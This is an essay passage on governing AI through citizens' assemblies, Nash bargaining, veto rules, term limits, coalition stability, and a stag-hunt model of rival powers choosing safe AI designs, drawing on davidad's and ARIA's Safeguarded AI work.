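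Snohomish County in Washington State asked the narrower question of how its own government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly of 40 randomly selected residents who met over three weekends in 2026 and discussed bias, accuracy, transparency and the environmental effects of data centres. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, gives the number of residents as 29, possibly because some of those selected didn't stay to the end. In July the county council recognised the assembly's work (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but this doesn't oblige the council to act on the recommendations.

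The Engaged California programme opened to every California resident in May 2026, and *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) gives the results from October. The themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The state says the recommendations will help guide policy. Its announcement doesn't give the number of participants. An open invitation attracts people who already care about the subject, so support for a theme among them is weak evidence of what Californians in general think. Snohomish County's random draw avoids much of that problem, but with a much smaller group.

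In all three exercises the organisers kept the final decision. The participants could not veto the outcome or insist on a fallback, so in bargaining terms they were advisers. An assembly with real power would need a rule such as one requiring the solver's designers either to adopt the floor the assembly sets, or to publish their reasons for departing from it and face a second vote.

A deeper problem for the neighbours is that an assembly's members may be drawn from a pool that excludes them. Snohomish County drew its members from the county, and California invited Californians, although companies based there sell AI to the whole world. An assembly on the grid that drew names from the operator's customer list would include only residents. They would probably recommend C, which the neighbours would also want, but only because the two groups' interests happen to coincide. If B had been worth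 90 to the residents and C 60, instead of the reverse, the same assembly would have had strong reason to recommend B.

Some campaigners want to draw assembly members from a wider population. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI governance, wants everyone affected by a community's decision about AI to have input into it. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. For the grid, the equivalent is to draw names from every region the power lines reach. That assembly would include the neighbours, but it would still need guardians to speak for the river and the customers of 2080.

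## Approving the result and keeping it in force

In davidad's 2022 post, stakeholders decide whether the solver's choice is ready to deploy after reading reports on it and on the status-quo trajectory. They decide by a weighted majority vote or by "something that a weighted majority prefers to majority vote".

For the grid, one report would describe winters under policy B, including how many hours homes would lose power and how much the neighbouring region would supply. The other would describe the same winters with the AI system switched off. Readers could notice mistakes that don't show in a table of utilities. If the residents' utility of 60 for B came from a model that left out the hospital, a doctor reading the report could point out the omission.

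### What happens after a "no"

Suppose a board of ten votes on B. Six members have the operator's preferences and four have the residents'. If rejecting B leaves the AI system off, which is worth 0 to both sides, all ten prefer B and approve it.

The result changes if a "no" lets the board pick a policy itself by majority. The six would then reject B and choose A, worth 100 to the operator and 20 to the residents. Because both sides can foresee this before the solver runs, the real disagreement point is (100, 20). That point is on the Pareto frontier, so the solver can only return A. If a rejection led to such a vote 80 per cent of the time and left the system off otherwise, the disagreement point would be (80, 16) and the Nash solution (91, 38). B remains the Nash solution only while the chance of such a vote is below about 56 per cent.

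A bargain can survive a majority vote if rejecting it leads to the same fallback that the solver used. The stakeholders need to agree on this rule before the solver runs, because a majority that expects to win a later vote has no reason to accept a compromise now.

If the operator and the residents each have half the votes, either can veto a policy. If the operator's side has 60 per cent, as on the board, it can approve any policy, and only the solver protects the residents. The second half of davidad's phrase allows a stricter rule, but only if the majority wants one. The six have no reason to want one if they expect to win every later vote, but they might if they didn't yet know which side would be in the majority. The stakeholders should therefore choose the voting rule before anyone sees the utilities.

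### Higher thresholds

A group can use a strict voting rule to strengthen its own negotiator. Suppose the residents accept a deal only if two thirds of households approve it, and just over a third of households reject anything worth less than 75 to the residents. The operator must then choose between (55, 75) and no deal, so it concedes, and the residents get 15 points more than under B. But if the operator could get 70 with its own controller, it would leave, and the residents would get nothing. Haller and Holden (1997), in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, describe how a supermajority rule can win a group a larger share but can also let a minority reject a deal that would have benefited the group.

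Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, model two groups that divide a fixed surplus. A higher threshold increases a group's total share and reduces inequality within the group. The group's size doesn't affect its total share. Gallego and Scoones (2005), in *The Art of Compromise*, model negotiations between two parliaments and find that agreements favour the representative who is least willing to compromise.

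If every group raises its threshold, the talks become harder to finish. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, study a proposer bargaining with two responders, who each privately know what they would get if the talks failed. When the proposal needs everyone's vote, a responder has a reason to vote "no" the first time, because this suggests a strong fallback and may bring a better offer. Under majority rule, this reason disappears because the proposer can do without a responder who seems likely to demand too much. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, show unanimity can also cause wasteful delay when people commit beforehand to a minimum share. A review that needs everyone's approval would therefore protect the residents, but it would also reward whoever held out longest.

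### Giving minorities a limited veto

Dong and colleagues look for rules between these extremes. They give three reasons for a society to refuse consent to an option: too few people accept it, it harms a cohesive minority disproportionately, or a decisively better option exists. A simple approval threshold addresses the first reason. Their disapproval veto core, the limited veto that left only B in the two-voter grid, addresses the second.

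Each of n voters can veto 1/n of the menu, and members of a group can combine their shares. To block a policy, all members of the group must find it unacceptable, and their combined share must be larger than the share of the menu made up of that policy and every other policy that they don't all prefer to it. On the board of ten, each member can veto 10 per cent of the menu, and each of the three policies makes up 33 per cent. Four members who rank A last and find it unacceptable have a combined 40 per cent, so they can block it, although a simple majority would pass it by six to four. Three members have only 30 per cent and can't.

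The economist Hervé Moulin, who developed the original version of this veto, showed in 1981 that if groups have more blocking power than their share of the voters, they will sometimes block every option. But a rule that always leaves an option can permit a policy that most people reject. Suppose three members accept only A, three accept only C, and four accept only B. The first six all rank B second, and the other four split evenly over whether A or C is worse. The disapproval veto core blocks A and C but permits B, because the six who reject B have no alternative that they all prefer to it.

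To fix this, Dong and colleagues propose an approval-weighted veto core, which divides the size of the objecting group by the number of people who accept the policy instead of the number of voters. The ratio for the six who reject B is then 6/4, or 150 per cent, so they can block it. No policy remains, and the AI system stays off. This rule never permits an option that fewer than half the voters accept. It adds little to the power of small groups but more to that of large ones. Ten voters in a hundred can block 11 per cent of the menu, up from 10, while forty can block 67 per cent, up from 40. On the board of ten, three objectors could now block A if the other seven accepted it, but two couldn't.

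| Members who rank A last and find it unacceptable | Simple majority | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of ten | permits A | blocks A | blocks A |
| Three of ten | permits A | permits A | blocks A |
| Two of ten | permits A | permits A | permits A |

The weighted version also handles changes in the electorate better. Suppose two new members join a board on which four people are blocking A. The new members find A unacceptable but rank it above B. The original four now have exactly 33 per cent of the budget, and blocking A takes more than that. The disapproval veto core would therefore permit A because two more people had objected to it. Such reversals happened regularly in Dong and colleagues' experiments, but the approval-weighted version rules them out.

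The outcome under both rules depends on who writes the menu. If the operator's engineers add a slightly milder copy of A, each policy makes up 25 per cent of the menu. Four objectors can block up to 40 per cent, so they can still block A, but to block the copy they would have to block both, which is 50 per cent. The copy therefore gets through under the disapproval veto core. The approval-weighted version still blocks it, but with three such copies, one would get through. Dong and colleagues also assume that voters are honest, but four members who would accept A might call it unacceptable to get a policy they prefer.

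### How the rules did on real preferences

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. In one, people ranked four AI-written answers to each ethical prompt and could mark answers as unacceptable. The others covered political elections, priorities for kidney transplants, the choices of autonomous vehicles, and 600 synthetic elections. The table covers the four datasets based on real people's answers. It shows the number of elections in which a rule permitted at least one option that it arguably shouldn't have.

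| Dataset | Elections | Majority approval permitted an option that a minority could block | Disapproval veto core permitted an option that fewer than half accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers to ethical prompts | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney priorities | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted version never failed either test on any dataset, as the proofs guarantee, so the other rules' failures are more informative. In the synthetic elections, majority approval failed the minority test 115 times. In a typical political election, the disapproval veto core permitted an option that only 4 per cent of voters accepted.

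To address the third reason for refusing consent, the researchers added a safeguard that compares options in pairs and permits only unanimously accepted options whenever there are any. In the elections on AI answers, 175 had at least one answer that everyone accepted. In 132 to 154 of those, rules without the safeguard still permitted answers that somebody had rejected. In the kidney elections, adding the safeguard usually cut the permitted set to almost a single option.

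None of these datasets involves parties who can walk away, so they don't test whether people would honour a deal. The rules seem most useful before bargaining, as a filter on the options the solver can choose from. If the operator's six members block C and the residents' four block A, the solver can only choose B. By Nash's independence axiom, a filter doesn't change the solution if it leaves that option available. A filter applied after the solver could reject its choice and leave the parties without an agreement.

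### When the term ends

A policy that everybody approves today may not suit them later. davidad suggested that the founding coalition might limit the main policy to some number of decades. The length would balance the harm of locking in certain choices against the time needed to solve a more ambitious form of alignment.

When the term ends, the parties bargain again, and their fallbacks may have changed. The operator may have learned from running the system how to deploy its own controller, worth 70 to it. If that controller takes over when the new talks fail, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (70, 0), and the Nash solution moves from B to (90, 40). The residents lose 20 points although nobody's preferences have changed.

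If the residents asked for compensation in the first term, the Nash rule would give them hardly any. Suppose both sides expect (90, 40) in the second term, and failure to agree now would leave the AI system off in both terms. The product of their total gains is then largest when the first term is worth about (78, 61), so the residents get one extra point in the first term to make up for losing 20 in the second.

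Bargaining over both terms at once is better. The solution is then B in both, and the operator has no reason to break the agreement later, because B gives it 80 and leaving gives it 70. It would have a reason to leave if its own controller turned out to be worth more than 80.

The parties could also agree in advance what happens if the renewal talks fail:

| If renewal talks fail | Result of the second bargain |
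|---|---|
| The operator's own controller takes over | (90, 40) |
| The AI system switches off, though the operator may leave during the talks | (80, 60) |
| The first policy continues | (80, 60), until both sides agree to change it |

The third arrangement defeats the purpose of a term limit, although it looks safest. Suppose cheaper reserves have raised C's value to the operator from 30 to 50. A new bargain from (0, 0) would give each side 70. If B continues by default, the operator can refuse anything worth less than 80 to it, and the residents stay at 60. The second arrangement allows the policy to change, but only if both sides believe that the system would switch off.

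The parties also need a rule for reopening the agreement before the term ends. A change that both sides want is easy to allow. A right for either side to reopen it at will would favour whichever side's fallback had improved since signing, and whichever side had lost a draw. States do try this, as when the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement and seek to rejoin on better terms. To prevent this, the agreement could list the events that justify new talks, such as the closure of a power station or the discovery of an affected group that the parties had missed. The solver would then reuse the original disagreement point unless the event itself had changed it. Someone independent would have to decide whether a listed event had happened.

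### Checking that the agreed policy is running

Each side must be able to check that the AI system follows the policy they approved. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis describes shared tools that would let several parties check proofs about each other's AI systems and confirm that the systems follow internationally agreed norms. Ammann points out that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. Otherwise, an operator could prove that one controller is safe and install another. She adds that some parties may need to check a proof without seeing the private information behind it.

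The 2024 thesis also calls for a backup policy, which takes over when the system can't verify that its main policy is safe. The parties should bargain over the backup too. If it kept large reserves, as C does, every switch to it would help the residents and cost the operator money, so the residents would gain from false alarms and the operator from missed alarms. A backup slightly worse than B for both sides would give neither a reason to tamper with the checks.

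### Groups that leave together

With three or more stakeholders, a group may leave together even if no member would leave alone. An agreement is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by leaving. If three towns can make 90 together and any two can make 70 without the third, no agreement is in the core, because giving every pair at least 70 would take 105, more than the 90 available.

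*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) finds the same problem in a theory of cooperation between distant agents whose decisions are correlated. In that theory, the Nash solution can be unstable, and sometimes no stable agreement improves on what the agents would get by acting independently. The paper suggests a different disagreement point that guarantees stability.

Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, keep each party's own disagreement point but require an agreement to give every group at least what it could get by leaving. Suppose the first two towns could make 70 without the third, and no other pair could. An equal split of 90 gives those two 60 together, so they would leave. Among the splits that would keep them in, 35, 35 and 20 has the largest product. If the solver instead treated 35 each as the first two towns' fallback, it would divide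 the remaining 20 equally among all three, and the third town would get less than 7. Vohra and Ray prove that a rule satisfies a modified version of Nash's axioms only if it maximizes a possibly weighted product within these limits. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, likewise choose the agreement with the largest product from the core, the set of agreements that no group could gain by leaving. Okada, in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games*, proves that bargainers in his model can sustain the Nash solution only if it is in the core.

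Vohra and Ray still find a stable split when every pair of towns can make 70. They assume that a breakaway group would share its gains by the same rule, so two towns that left together would get 35 each. A town that already has 35 then gains nothing by leaving to form a pair, so a split of 35, 35 and 20 is stable. However, the rule doesn't determine which town gets 20.

The choice of rule also affects whether groups hold together. Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and colleagues (2023), in *Solidarity to achieve stability*, prove that a stable division into groups always exists if newcomers to a group never make some existing members better off and others worse off. They also discuss Marek Pycia's 2012 result that, under certain conditions, a stable division always exists when groups share by the Nash rule but may not when they share by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. This is a further argument for the Nash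 rule when stakeholders are free to regroup.

Leaving an agreement on AI is harder to model, because what a group gets after leaving depends on what everyone else does. For example, two companies that left a joint project would fare differently if the others carried on together than if the project collapsed. Vohra and Ray extend their theory to such cases and find that sometimes no stable arrangement is efficient.

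### Would rival powers join?

The 2024 thesis includes a simple model of whether two rival powers would commit to AI with quantitative safety guarantees instead of racing with mainstream designs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), the earlier version of the document, gives these numbers:

- Mainstream AI ends in an accident half the time and the safe design 0.6 per cent of the time. An accident is worth 0 to both powers.
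- Winning the race with mainstream AI that works is worth 1. Losing to such a rival leaves a power with 0.1.
- Powers that make the same choice have even odds of winning. A power on the safe path beats a mainstream rival 5 per cent of the time.
- The safe design earns about 17 per cent of mainstream AI's value for ten years and the full value after that. With future returns discounted at 5.33 per cent a year, it keeps about 66 per cent of the total.
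- Whoever loses a race to a safe design still gets at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets, because the powers share the benefits.

The table shows what one power expects.

| This power's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Most of the 0.08 comes from the 95 per cent of cases in which the rival wins. Half of those wins end in an accident, and the other half leave 0.1. The remaining 5 per cent of cases add about 0.03.

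These payoffs form a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by refusing if the other refuses. If the safe path kept only between about 28 and 51 per cent of the value, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each power would do better with mainstream AI whatever the other did, although both would prefer joint safety to a race. Below about 28 per cent, both would prefer the race even to joint safety, a situation the thesis calls deadlock.

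Dalrymple judged that opinion in 2024 made the situation a deadlock, because people expected the safe path to take 30 years and to earn only 3 per cent of mainstream AI's value in the meantime. A successful programme was meant to change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, just enough to make it a stag hunt. The thesis also gives the target as under 15 years and over 5 per cent. At exactly those limits, the safe path would keep about 49 per cent of the value, slightly too little for a stag hunt.

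Even in a stag hunt, each power has to trust the other. By the numbers in the table, a power should choose the safe path only if it thinks its rival is more than 57 per cent likely to do the same. If one power expected to win four mainstream races out of five, its payoff from a race would rise to 0.41 and that threshold would rise to 69 per cent. The model treats the two powers as equals, so it understates how hard it is to persuade the one that is ahead.

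*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the same distinction to nuclear weapons. Suppose a country loses 1 by building them and takes 2 from its rival if it alone builds them. Each country then does better by building them, whatever the other does, so the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both have weapons that would destroy both countries, the choice of whether to use them can be a stag hunt. Rival powers might similarly find it easier to agree on how they use powerful AI than on whether to build it.

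Events since 2024 bear on several of the assumptions, the most important being the accident risk of one half. If both powers put that risk below about 34 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. According to Lawfare, which covers law and national security, the G7's 2025 statement on AI prosperity turned away from the technology's risks to focus almost exclusively on its benefits, part of a wider shift among liberal democracies. Governments may have had several reasons for this, but it doesn't suggest that they expect a disaster half the time.

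With the faster AI progress that Dalrymple described to ARIA in 2025, a power on the safe path would give up larger gains each year it waits. But faster progress could also shorten the wait. If new AI models cut the safe path's restricted period from ten years to five, the path would keep about 81 per cent of the value in the model.

Ammann judges that timely international consensus has become less likely. In the model, that judgement fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt in which neither side trusts the other. The societal resilience she now aims for might make joining a consensus easier. If better defences let the loser of a race keep half of what the winner gets instead of a tenth, a power would need to be only 41 per cent confident, down from 57, that its rival would choose the safe path before choosing it too.
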